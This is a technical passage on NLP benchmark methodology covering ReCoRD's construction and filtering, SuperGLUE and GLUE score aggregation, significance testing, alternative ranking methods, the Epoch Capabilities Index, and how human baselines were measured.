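The program worked on 170,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. About 148,000 came from a collection that anyone could download with a public script, so a team could have looked up the missing names. Zhang and colleagues therefore gathered another 22,000 from the two websites, and about 70 per cent of the development and test queries come from these. The new articles were also public, so they give weak protection against contamination in models trained on much of the web.

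News articles suit the purpose because the first few paragraphs usually summarise the event and the rest adds details. The program used the opening paragraphs and the editors' bullet-point highlights as the passage, and looked for query sentences in the rest of the article. A query sentence had to be a statement of at least 10 tokens and could not share three consecutive words with the passage. It also had to contain at least one name, and the passage had to mention everyone and everything the sentence named. The program then made a separate query for each name by deleting it from the sentence. This produced 770,000 triples of a passage, a query and the accepted answers.

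One CNN article is about a lawsuit over Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". In the passage, the estate of Randy California, the guitarist in the band Spirit, claims the song was taken from the band's "Taurus". A later sentence in the article says that, according to the suit, parts of the song sound almost identical to parts of "Taurus". The program deleted "Taurus" from that sentence, and the candidate answers are the names in the passage, such as Led Zeppelin, Jimmy Page and "Taurus".

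Zhang and colleagues point out that the reader needs some common sense here, to know that songs people call similar probably sound alike. But the reader can find the answer more easily by elimination, because the missing name has to be a song and the passage names only two, one of which is already in the query.

### The two filters

| Stage | Triples left |
|---|---|
| Program generates the queries | 770,000 |
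| Reading model removes those it can answer | 244,000 |
| One crowdworker answers correctly | 122,000 |
| Second crowdworker checks the development and test queries | 120,730 |

The reading model was SAN (Stochastic Answer Network), one of the best of 2018. Zhang and colleagues split the triples into five parts, trained SAN on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each part was tested once. They then removed the 68 per cent of queries that SAN had answered correctly.

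Each of the remaining 244,000 queries then went to a crowdworker, and half of the workers' answers matched the reference answer. A query needed only one worker's correct answer to qualify for the training set. Each of the 22,000 queries intended for development and testing went to a second worker, and the team kept the 20,000 that both workers had answered correctly.

Quality control was light. The team blocked workers who got less than 20 per cent right, which excluded 51 of 2,257 workers. Choosing names at random scores 18.6 per cent on the finished test set, so the rule excluded few workers beyond those clicking at random.

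### The task, and how much common sense it needs

Zhang and colleagues define the task as choosing the name that makes the completed sentence most likely:

e* = argmax P(Q(e) | p, M), over all e in E

Here *p* is the passage, *E* is the set of names marked in it, Q(*e*) is the query with the name *e* in the gap, and *M* is the machine answering the query. This standard is looser than entailment because the passage doesn't have to prove the completed sentence, as long as the other names fit less well. The machine can also compare the candidates, which WNLI and MultiRC don't allow.

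ReCoRD is both a cloze and a multiple-choice task, and since every answer appears in the passage, a system can also treat it as span extraction. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, criticise the usual classification of tasks because the cloze and multiple-choice categories can overlap.

Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 queries from the development set by what answering them requires. They judged that 75 needed common sense, 10 could be answered from partial clues such as a shared word, 6 needed several sentences and 3 needed only paraphrase. The other 6 were ambiguous. The most frequent kind of common sense, in about half of the 75, was knowledge of what things are typically like. Knowledge of cause and effect came next, for example that a car thief may go to jail.

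Schlegel and colleagues got a very different result when they examined 50 queries by hand. They put 31 of them (62 per cent) under plain retrieval, and only 9 needed intuitive knowledge. Another 17 could be answered only by ruling out the other candidates. (Their text gives 38 per cent for this last group, but their detailed table gives 34.)

The difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, so the two teams must have applied different standards. One of Zhang and colleagues' common-sense examples is about a tennis match in which Daniela Hantuchova beat Venus Williams. According to the query, Hantuchova was leading in the second set before someone "hit her stride". A reader needs to know how tennis works to follow this fully, but can also answer by picking the other player. The 75 per cent is probably best understood as the share of queries where common sense helps,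 some of which have an easier solution.

Eliminating implausible candidates doesn't always leave a single answer. In one of Schlegel and colleagues' examples, the query mentions Israel's continuing occupation of "X territories", and the expected answer is "Palestinian". Most of the other candidates, such as "Benjamin Netanyahu" and "Paris", clearly don't fit, but "West Bank" arguably does.

### How the answers are scored

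An answer counts as an exact match if it matches any accepted form of the name. F1 is again based on shared words, and the score is the highest F1 across the accepted forms. Both metrics ignore punctuation and articles such as "the".

In one example, the footballer Diego Forlan explains why he is happy to be leaving Atletico Madrid, and the accepted answers are "Diego Forlan" and "Forlan". Suppose a system that can mark any stretch of text answers "star Diego Forlan":

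| Accepted answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Forlan | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Forlan | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The system gets an F1 of 0.8 and an exact match of 0. If it had answered "Forlan", it would have scored 1 on both.

SuperGLUE averages F1 and exact match for ReCoRD, as it does for MultiRC, but on ReCoRD the two scores are almost the same. This is because a system choosing from the marked names usually picks either the right name or one that shares no words with it. Human F1 is only 0.4 points above human exact match, compared with about 30 points on MultiRC.

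### From 45 to over 90 per cent

The table shows scores on the test set. The BERT score and the repeated-name baseline come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| BERT (2019) | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| SAN | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| DocQA | 38.5 | 39.8 |
| QANet | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Name most similar to the other candidates | 32.5 | 33.4 |
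| ASReader | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Random name | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| Language model | 17.6 | 18.2 |

DocQA, QANet and ASReader are reading models from 2016 to 2018. The random score is surprisingly high for passages with about 17 marked names, probably because a story repeats the names of its main characters and they are often the answer. The repeated-name baseline exploits this by picking the candidate that shares the most words with the others. It doesn't use the query, yet it beats ASReader, which was trained on the task, so a score in the low thirties is not evidence that a model can read.

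Adding ELMo's pre-trained word vectors raised DocQA's exact match by 7 points. In one query, a Mr Chalmers walks up to a woman and says "Hello, I'm X". DocQA alone answered "New Zealand", while the version with ELMo answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ELMo had learned that a person's name usually follows "I'm". This is useful, but it mostly concerns which kind of name fits.

BERT's F1 was 25 points above that of the previous year's best system. A small part of this lead may come from BERT scoring only the marked names, while DocQA, SAN and QANet searched the whole text. About 6 per cent of the answers from DocQA and QANet were not marked names. Zhang and colleagues say that using the marked names could gain these systems 6 per cent, but that assumes every such answer would become correct. At least 19 points of BERT's lead must therefore have another source, presumably mostly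 its pre-training.

Models quickly closed the remaining gap with people. *LUKE* (2020) reports an F1 of 82.7 for a system based on XLNet, another pre-trained model, with rules for checking its answers, and 90.6 for a group of RoBERTa models working together. The paper's own model, also called LUKE, rates how well each marked name fits the blank, and it scored higher than both.

### Why ReCoRD suited SuperGLUE

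As with BoolQ, it is partly an inference that ReCoRD met SuperGLUE's criteria. Its difficulty is well documented, since BERT scored 19.9 points below people. The articles were written for the general public, so most queries shouldn't need specialist knowledge. Scoring is simple because every answer is a name and the data lists its accepted forms. The dataset had been public for some months, and its test answers were private.

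The format was also convenient because BERT could use much the same set-up as for COPA. ReCoRD fits the licensing requirement least obviously, because news companies own the text, but Wang and colleagues required every task to allow research use.

ReCoRD's size may also have been a reason to include it. Its 100,730 training queries make up about four fifths of SuperGLUE's training examples (counting MultiRC by question), although the task contributes only one eighth of the overall score.

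### How the filters affect the human score

The human score of 91.3 is for queries that two workers had already answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from another worker's new answer to each query, but the selection had already removed queries that people tend to get wrong.

Nearly all of this effect came from the first check. The first worker was right on 50 per cent of the queries. On those, the second worker was right on about 91 per cent (20,000 of 22,000), and on the ones that both got right, the third scored 91.3, so the second check hardly raised the score. This suggests that there were roughly two kinds of query, some that most workers answer correctly and others for which almost nobody gives the reference answer.

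Removing the second kind was reasonable if those queries were broken, for example because the program had misidentified a name. But if answering them took knowledge that few workers have, removing them makes human performance look better and discards queries on which a machine with broader knowledge might have done better. A worker's wrong answer doesn't show whether the query was broken or required uncommon knowledge.

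Together, the two filters greatly widened the gap between people and machines. SAN answered 68 per cent of the original queries correctly. Even if workers had answered all of those correctly, plus half of the remaining 32 per cent, they would have scored 84 per cent. The gap on the original queries was therefore at most about 16 points, compared with 51.5 on the finished test set. Some of the increase is legitimate, because the original set contained queries that nobody could answer. Even so, the 2018 gap is a poor guide to how much better people were at reading ordinary news.

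Other features of the human baseline lower the score. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 on the tasks for which SuperGLUE's team measured human performance. They suggest that low pay may be one reason systems now lead by so much. The score also comes from one worker per query, while SuperGLUE's team took a majority vote of five. But sampling error is negligible, because people answered all 10,000 test queries.

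Ambiguous queries limit everyone's score. One passage mentions two experts on "ambiverts", people who are neither clearly introverts nor extroverts, and the query asks which of them gave some advice. The reference answer is Adam Grant, but Vanessa Van Edwards fits just as well. If two workers each choose between two such names at random, both will pick the reference answer a quarter of the time, so some of these queries get through the filter.

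If 6 per cent of the queries are like this, a perfect reader would get half of those right and score 97. The sample was only 100 queries, so a perfect reader's score could be anywhere from about 95 to 99. The best five systems on SuperGLUE's leaderboard in 2023 had F1 scores between 94.2 and 96.4 on ReCoRD, so they may already have reached that limit. They may have outscored people largely because the workers hurried, or because the systems had learned which name a news writer is likely to use.

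The human filter produced fairly clean data. Schlegel and colleagues found 4 debatable answers and no wrong ones in the 50 ReCoRD queries they sampled, far fewer than in their MultiRC sample.

### What filtering against one model does

SuperGLUE's ReCoRD task includes examples selected because a model failed on them, though that model was SAN, not BERT. Such examples might be hard mainly for SAN and similar models. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because SAN, retrained on the finished dataset, did about as well as the other systems without ELMo. If the queries had exploited weaknesses particular to SAN, it should have scored lowest.

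That is fair evidence, but the models it was compared with were not very different. SAN shares many components with DocQA, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why QANet did better than DocQA on paraphrase. The comparison uses only three queries, so it is weak evidence either way.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They used each of 18 models to filter the development sets of four other datasets, automatically removing examples that simple classifiers could answer from the model's internal representations. Most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45 per cent after it was filtered with the strongest model.

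The filtered sets were harder for every model, but especially for the one used as the filter. All but the weakest models dropped several places in the ranking when tested on data they had been used to filter, and none rose. SAN may have avoided this drop because Zhang and colleagues also filtered the training data, so it could learn from the kind of query it had previously got wrong. The models in the later study trained on unfiltered examples.

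Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filtering model, the less human annotators agreed on the remaining examples. The examples a model fails on include many with doubtful labels, which may partly explain why ReCoRD's workers missed half of the queries that SAN had failed on. ReCoRD's second filter is a sensible remedy, but it creates the bias in the human score.

Human checking cannot restore queries that the first filter removed. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a benchmark doesn't have to defeat current models to be useful, and that defeating them isn't enough to make it useful. Filtering can remove the queries that test skills the task requires but the filtering model already has. The clearest case in ReCoRD is paraphrase. Only 3 of the 100 sampled queries depend on it, so a new model that was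 bad at recognising paraphrases would lose few points.

The filter matters less for SuperGLUE than it did in 2018, because BERT was not used in the filtering and answered 71 per cent of the remaining queries. The 20-point gap between BERT and people is therefore better evidence of difficulty than the 46-point gap between the best system in the original paper and people. It still depends on a human score measured on queries that were chosen because people could answer them.

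## How eight tasks become one score, and what the average hides

BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD supply three of the eight task scores that make up SuperGLUE's overall score. If a task has two measures, such as F1 and exact match, the server first averages them into one task score. It then takes the plain mean of the eight task scores. GLUE does the same with its nine tasks. Wang and colleagues gave every task the same weight because they had no fair way to choose different weights.

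The table shows this calculation for the majority baseline, BERT++ (the stronger of the two BERT baselines) and humans. The last column shows how much of the gap between the majority baseline and the human score BERT++ closes.

| Task | Majority baseline | BERT++ | People | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 63% |
| CB | 35.05 | 87.55 | 97.35 | 84% |
| COPA | 50.0 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 48% |
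| MultiRC | 30.7 | 47.05 | 66.85 | 45% |
| ReCoRD | 32.95 | 71.65 | 91.5 | 66% |
| RTE | 50.3 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 66% |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 65% |
| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 100.0 | −2% |
| Overall | 47.1 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 57% |

A program that ignores the text already scores 47.1, so BERT++'s score of 71.5 is less impressive than it looks. The average also hides how much BERT++'s performance varies by task, since it does nearly as well as people on CB but has learned nothing useful on WSC.

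Averaging within each task first also affects the result. If the server averaged all eleven measures at once, the three tasks with two measures each would count double. BERT++ would then score 70.7 and people 88.5.

### How much one task can move the total

A point on any task adds an eighth of a point to the overall score, but scores vary much more on some tasks than on others. BERT++ beats plain BERT by 2.5 points overall, and 1.0 of those points comes from CB, which has only 250 test questions. CB's F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for its three labels, so the rare "neutral" label determines a third of the F1 and a sixth of the task score. The few neutral examples can move the overall score by up to 2.1 points.

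MultiRC matters most for comparisons with people, because the human score there is only 66.85. A system that scored 76 on MultiRC and matched people on the other seven tasks would lead them by 1.1 points overall. People score 100 on COPA and WSC, so no system can beat them there. A perfect system would beat people by 10.2 points overall, and about two thirds of that lead would come from MultiRC and WiC. A lead on MultiRC and WiC can hide a large deficit elsewhere. For example, a system 9 points ahead of people on MultiRC and 9 points behind on WSC would tie with them overall if the other scores were equal.

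The overall human score also depends on how MultiRC is measured. It would be 91.7 if SuperGLUE used only F1 for this task, and 87.9 with only exact match. Without MultiRC, people would average 93.1 on the remaining seven tasks.

The two weakest baselines are the majority baseline and one that represents a text by averaging the vectors of its words. The word-averaging baseline came last, with 44.3 overall, because of its MultiRC score. Its F1 on that task was 0.0, presumably because it marked almost no options as correct, while the majority baseline got 61.1 by marking them all as correct. Without MultiRC, the word-averaging baseline would lead by about 51 to 49.

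GLUE has a more consequential example. In early July 2019 the top system, a group of XLNet models, scored 88.4 overall, against 87.1 for people. It was ahead of people on only four of the nine tasks. Its score on WNLI, the pronoun task, was 90.4, according to the leaderboard results reproduced in *RoBERTa*. Many earlier entries had simply given the majority answer there and scored 65.1. The difference of 25.3 points is worth 2.8 points overall, more than twice XLNet's lead over people. The comparison therefore depends on how one treats a single task with 146 test questions:

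| Treatment of WNLI | XLNet | People | XLNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 88.4 | 87.1 | 1.3 |
| XLNet gives the majority answer | 85.6 | 87.1 | −1.5 |
| Task left out | 88.2 | 86.0 | 2.2 |

XLNet earned its score on WNLI, though people still scored higher, at about 96. But high scores on this task often took a special method, such as the one Kocijan and colleagues introduced, which compares the nouns a pronoun could refer to. The RoBERTa team used a version of it on SuperGLUE's copy of the data, which meant discarding more than half of the training examples. The method is a reasonable way to solve pronoun problems, but a team that adopts it can gain almost 3 points overall without improving its model on any other task.

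Because every task has equal weight, the average also depends on what counts as one task. If Wang and colleagues had entered the four datasets behind RTE as separate tasks, and BERT++ and people had matched their RTE scores on each, SuperGLUE would have eleven tasks, and the averages would be 73.5 for BERT++ and 90.8 for people.

### How small a difference the scores can show

WSC has 146 test questions, so each is worth 0.7 points on the task and almost 0.09 overall. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

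√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error on WSC is 2.5 points when the score is near 90 per cent, so a system with a true accuracy of 90 per cent could score from 85 to 95.

Averaging eight tasks reduces the error less than one might expect, because three tasks with small test sets contribute most of it. If a system scores about 90 on every task, and MultiRC's test set is counted as 1,800 independent questions, each simply right or wrong, the standard error of the overall score is about 0.46 points. WSC, CB and COPA together have only 896 of the roughly 20,000 test questions, but they account for 86 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard error), and WSC alone accounts for almost half. Questions about the same MultiRC paragraph are not independent, but counting only the 166 paragraphs would raise the standard error to at most about 0.53 points. The calculation also assumes 3,000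 test examples for RTE. SuperGLUE's table lists 300, but GLUE gives 3,000 for the same data, so a zero is probably missing.

If every question counted equally, the error would fall to about 0.2 points. The scores would hardly change, at 71.8 for BERT++ and 88.8 for people, but ReCoRD would determine half of the result. Weighting the tasks equally prevents this but makes the score about twice as noisy.

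Two systems take the same test, and many of their errors coincide, so comparing them requires a different calculation. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first system alone is right on *a* questions and the second alone on *b*, the test statistic is

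(*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Suppose one system correctly answers eight WSC questions that the other misses, and misses two that the other gets right. It leads by six questions, or 4.1 points, but the statistic is 3.6, so the lead could be due to chance.

Card and colleagues asked how often GLUE's test sets are large enough to detect a real improvement. The probability of detecting one is called statistical power, and researchers usually want it to be at least 80 per cent. The team collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and used ten strong models' test predictions to estimate how often such models agree. From these, they estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that a test would detect with 80 per cent power.

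| Task | Average claimed gain | Gain needed | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 1.72 | 5.26 | 147 |
| MRPC | 0.63 | 1.62 | 1,725 |
| SST-2 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1,821 |
| RTE | 3.89 | 1.23 | 3,000 |
| QNLI | 1.31 | 0.55 | 5,463 |
| QQP | 0.36 | 0.11 | 390,965 |

The best system on WNLI scored 94.5 per cent, leaving about eight wrong answers. To be reliably recognised as better, a new system would need to gain 5.26 points, or almost eight questions, so it would have to correct nearly all of those errors. (Card and colleagues count one more WNLI example than the GLUE paper does.) On MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed gain was also too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues suggested expanding those two test sets or no longer using them to compare models.

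Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimate that only about half of the claimed improvements would have passed one. Low power also tends to inflate published improvements, because a small real gain can reach significance on a small test set only if chance exaggerates it.

Card and colleagues analyzed only single tasks and left improvements across several tasks for later work. The same assumptions give a rough estimate for SuperGLUE. If two systems both score about 90, and one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions in each task, the standard error of the difference between their overall scores is about half a point, so a lead of less than about one point could easily be chance.

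### Ranking by places instead of points

An average works best if a point means roughly the same on every task. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argue in *What are the best systems?* that it often doesn't, because benchmarks mix measures with different scales. Their invented example compares three systems on six tasks where lower scores are better. Scores range from 10 to 15 on one task and are 5 or less on the others. The task with the large numbers determines the ranking by average score, which is the reverse of the ranking they get by adding up each system's places across the tasks.

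Colombo and colleagues borrow their alternative from voting theory, treating each task as a voter that ranks the systems. The ideal overall ranking, called the Kemeny consensus, reverses as few pairs of systems as possible from the task rankings. Finding it is generally too slow when there are many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's places on all the tasks and ranks the systems from lowest total to highest.

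On the real leaderboards, the mean and the Borda count gave the same top three systems for both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Over all 24 SuperGLUE systems, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.91, so about 12 of the 276 pairs changed order. For the 105 GLUE systems it was 0.92, and one entry rose from eleventh place under the mean to eighth under the Borda count. Colombo and colleagues counted SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets as tasks, so their ranking by mean isn't quite the official one.

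The order at the top can change when two systems are close. On the leaderboard of 25 July 2019, RoBERTa was first with 88.5 and XLNet was second with 88.4. The table ranks them against MT-DNN and ALICE, the other two systems that the RoBERTa paper lists. Tied systems each get the average of their places.

| Task | XLNet | RoBERTa | XLNet's place | RoBERTa's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.0 | 90.5 | 2 | 1 |
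| QNLI | 98.6 | 98.9 | 2 | 1 |
| QQP | 90.3 | 90.2 | 2 | 3 |
| RTE | 86.3 | 88.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| SST-2 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 1 | 2 |
| MRPC | 93.0 | 92.3 | 1 | 4 |
| CoLA | 67.8 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| STS-B | 91.6 | 92.2 | 2 | 1 |
| WNLI | 90.4 | 89.0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sum of places | | | 17 | 19 |

XLNet wins by this count, though the places are approximate because the paper gives only one measure for some tasks that have two. The example also shows a weakness of the method. XLNet and RoBERTa each beat the other on four tasks and tie on CoLA. XLNet comes out ahead only because MT-DNN and ALICE fall between them on MRPC, which pushes RoBERTa from second place to fourth. All four MRPC scores lie within 0.7 points of one another, less than half the gain that Card and colleagues think can be reliably detected on that task.

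So a Borda ranking can depend on which other systems have entered, and a team could exploit this on a public leaderboard by submitting variants of its own system. A chance difference in scores can also move a system several places. The mean has neither problem, but it isn't much better at separating these two systems. RoBERTa leads by 0.1 points, and two more correct answers on WNLI would change the mean by more than that.

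Colombo and colleagues argue that their Borda ranking is more robust than a ranking by means. They repeatedly ranked the systems on a random subset of the tasks and compared the result with the ranking from all the tasks. On both GLUE and SuperGLUE, the Borda ranking changed less. This stability is an advantage if the choice of tasks is somewhat arbitrary, as SuperGLUE's was. But each method was compared only with its own ranking from all the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the Borda ranking picks the better systems.

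When one model scores higher than another on every task, any reasonable way of combining the scores will rank that model higher. By 28 October 2019, for example, a newer XLNet entry scored higher than RoBERTa on all nine GLUE tasks, according to the results in *XLNet* (2019).

### Choosing weights for a purpose

Another option is to let the weights depend on the use, since no set is right for everyone. Someone who wants a system to answer questions about documents might count only BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD. BERT++ would then score 65.9 and people 82.5. Someone who needs to check whether claims follow from a text might count only CB and RTE, on which BERT++ would score 83.3 and people 95.5.

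Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Each index weights a set of capabilities by how often they come up in the field's real tasks, based on a classification of work activities. SuperGLUE had no such reason for its weights. However, this method accounts for how common a task is, not how serious a mistake would be. It would also be hard to apply to SuperGLUE, because few jobs involve tasks like deciding whether a pronoun refers to a marked noun.

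### Why a single number is still useful

Wang and colleagues wanted a simple measure of progress that would be hard to game. A fixed average helps because a team can't choose after the fact which tasks count. It also gives a team some reason to work on all the tasks, including those where its model does badly. Readers can still see what the average leaves out, since GLUE's website also shows the score for each task.

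A single number loses less information if systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others. There is good evidence that current models do. The *benchmark correlations* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the rankings of models tested on 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 when they are in the same category and 0.68 when they are in different ones. These are modern benchmarks and models, so the figures may not apply to SuperGLUE's tasks in 2019.

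If all eight tasks ranked systems in the same order, one task would be enough to produce the overall ranking. The more the tasks disagree, the more new information each one gives researchers, but the more the overall ranking depends on which tasks the team chose. Because GLUE and SuperGLUE were both designed for variety, some of this instability is unavoidable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can use SuperGLUE's average to compare only systems tested on the same eight tasks. This practical limit became more serious as benchmarks multiplied. Once the best systems score near the maximum, researchers move to harder tests, and the old and new averages have no common scale.

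Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model *m* has a single capability *C*ₘ, and that a benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b. The expected score is

score = σ(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

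The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A computer adjusts capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, the larger relative of the Winograd data, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande, and 26 and 50 per cent on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on the easy benchmark and 24 on the hard one. A plain average counts these points equally, so a model could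 appear to have improved less simply because the test was too easy for it.

The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The theory normally uses each answer to each question, but Ho and colleagues use only a model's total score on each benchmark because the individual answers are often unavailable. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Their list includes SuperGLUE as a single benchmark with one mean score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the index now uses Bayesian modelling, which adds estimates of uncertainty. The fit now covers 59 benchmarks, and according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page, the index has values for 264 models.

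The index partly shares SuperGLUE's weighting problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. The choice is as arbitrary as counting RTE as one task or four. One of their appendix tables also lists BoolQ separately from SuperGLUE. If both were in the fit, BoolQ's questions would count twice.

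A single capability is also a simplification. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81 per cent of the variation on average, but its errors are systematic. Some of Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Two models with the same index value can therefore be good at different things, as can two systems with the same SuperGLUE score.

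Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by repeating the analysis 100 times, leaving some out at random each time. The estimated pace of progress at the frontier had a median of 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95 per cent of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring about the long-term trend, but less so about the order of the leading models, because the top ten were all within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress.

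The index also lacks a server like SuperGLUE's, which scores every entry in the same way on withheld answers. Many of its scores come from outside sources, with different prompts and settings, and some come from developers who may publish only their best results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias, but a developer who optimises for certain benchmarks can still make its models look more capable than they are. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which the major AI companies had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the estimated pace. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate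 effect.

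## How people and machines compared, from 2018 to the present

Both leaderboards rank people alongside machines. Most of the people who produced the human scores were crowdworkers who had practised on 20 or 30 examples, while the systems had usually trained on thousands.

### Where the human scores come from

Nangia and Bowman used the same procedure to measure crowdworkers' performance on all nine GLUE tasks. Each worker first read brief instructions and answered 20 examples from the development set, and could click to see the right answers. Workers who got fewer than 65 per cent right could not continue, a low threshold meant only to encourage some effort. Five people then labelled each of 500 random test examples per task (145 for WNLI). Nangia and Bowman took the majority answer, or the average for the similarity ratings in STS-B. The overall human score was 87.1.

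In May 2019 people were still ahead of the best systems on six of the nine tasks. They did worst relative to the machines on QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. People who had practised on 20 examples scored an F1 of 59.5, against 72.1 for BERT. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing instructions that matched the QQP labels, whereas BERT could learn the labellers' conventions from 364,000 examples. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its F1 fell to 55.8, below the human score, and with 5,000 it was 61.0, slightly above it.

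On the examples where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. Nangia and Bowman suggest that unclear guidelines had lowered people's scores on the other examples. That is plausible, but some of the widening would be expected anyway, because people usually find the examples they all agree on easy. CoLA, the grammar task, provides better evidence that the human baseline is low. Five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on it in an earlier study, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers.

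Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure for SuperGLUE's BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC tasks. Workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median went on to the test questions. For CB, they practised on examples that the benchmark had left out because annotators disagreed about them, so the practice was harder than the test. The team took the human scores for the other four tasks from earlier papers, which had used different methods.

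| Task | Test examples people answered | Test examples in total | How the answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | Majority of five |
| CB | 100 | 250 | Majority of five |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | Majority of five |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | Majority of five |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | Majority of five |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | Average of individual scores |
| MultiRC | Part of the test set | 1,800 | Majority of four |
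| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | One worker per query |

Most of these counts come from Declerck and colleagues. They also list MultiRC as fully covered, but the human estimate covers only part of SuperGLUE's test set. Their count of 166 is the number of paragraphs.

The last column matters because a vote of five people usually beats a typical individual. The human score of 80.0 on WiC is for one person, but the 89.0 on BoolQ comes from a small group's vote. The human average over the eight tasks therefore mixes individual and group scores, and doesn't show how well any one person or group would do.

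### The record

Machines passed the human score on GLUE within about 15 months of its launch:

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best launch baseline | 70.0 |
| 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 90.3 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.8 |
| | People | 87.1 |

T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, and its score comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). DeBERTa develops BERT's design further, and both the model and its score come from Microsoft.

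Models took a little under 20 months to pass the human score on SuperGLUE. The next table gives the overall score and the scores on the three passage-reading tasks. For MultiRC and ReCoRD, the first number is F1 and the second is exact match.

| Date | System | Overall | BoolQ | MultiRC | ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT++ | 71.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 / 24.1 | 72.0 / 71.3 |
| By October 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 | 87.1 | 84.4 / 52.5 | 90.6 / 90.0 |
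| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 88.1 / 63.3 | 94.1 / 93.4 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 71.8 | 76.4 | 75.4 / 30.5 | 91.1 / 90.2 |
| December 2020 | DeBERTa, one model | 89.9 | 90.4 | 88.2 / 63.7 | 94.5 / 94.1 |
| January 2021 | T5 + Meena | 90.2 | 91.3 | 88.3 / 63.0 | 94.2 / 93.5 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models | 90.3 | 90.4 | 88.2 / 63.7 | 94.5 / 94.1 |
| 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 88.6 / – | 94.7 / – |
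| 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | 91.2 | 92.4 | 89.6 / – | 95.1 / – |
| October 2022 | Vega v2 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 88.2 / – | 94.4 / – |
| | People | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.8 / 51.9 | 91.7 / 91.3 |

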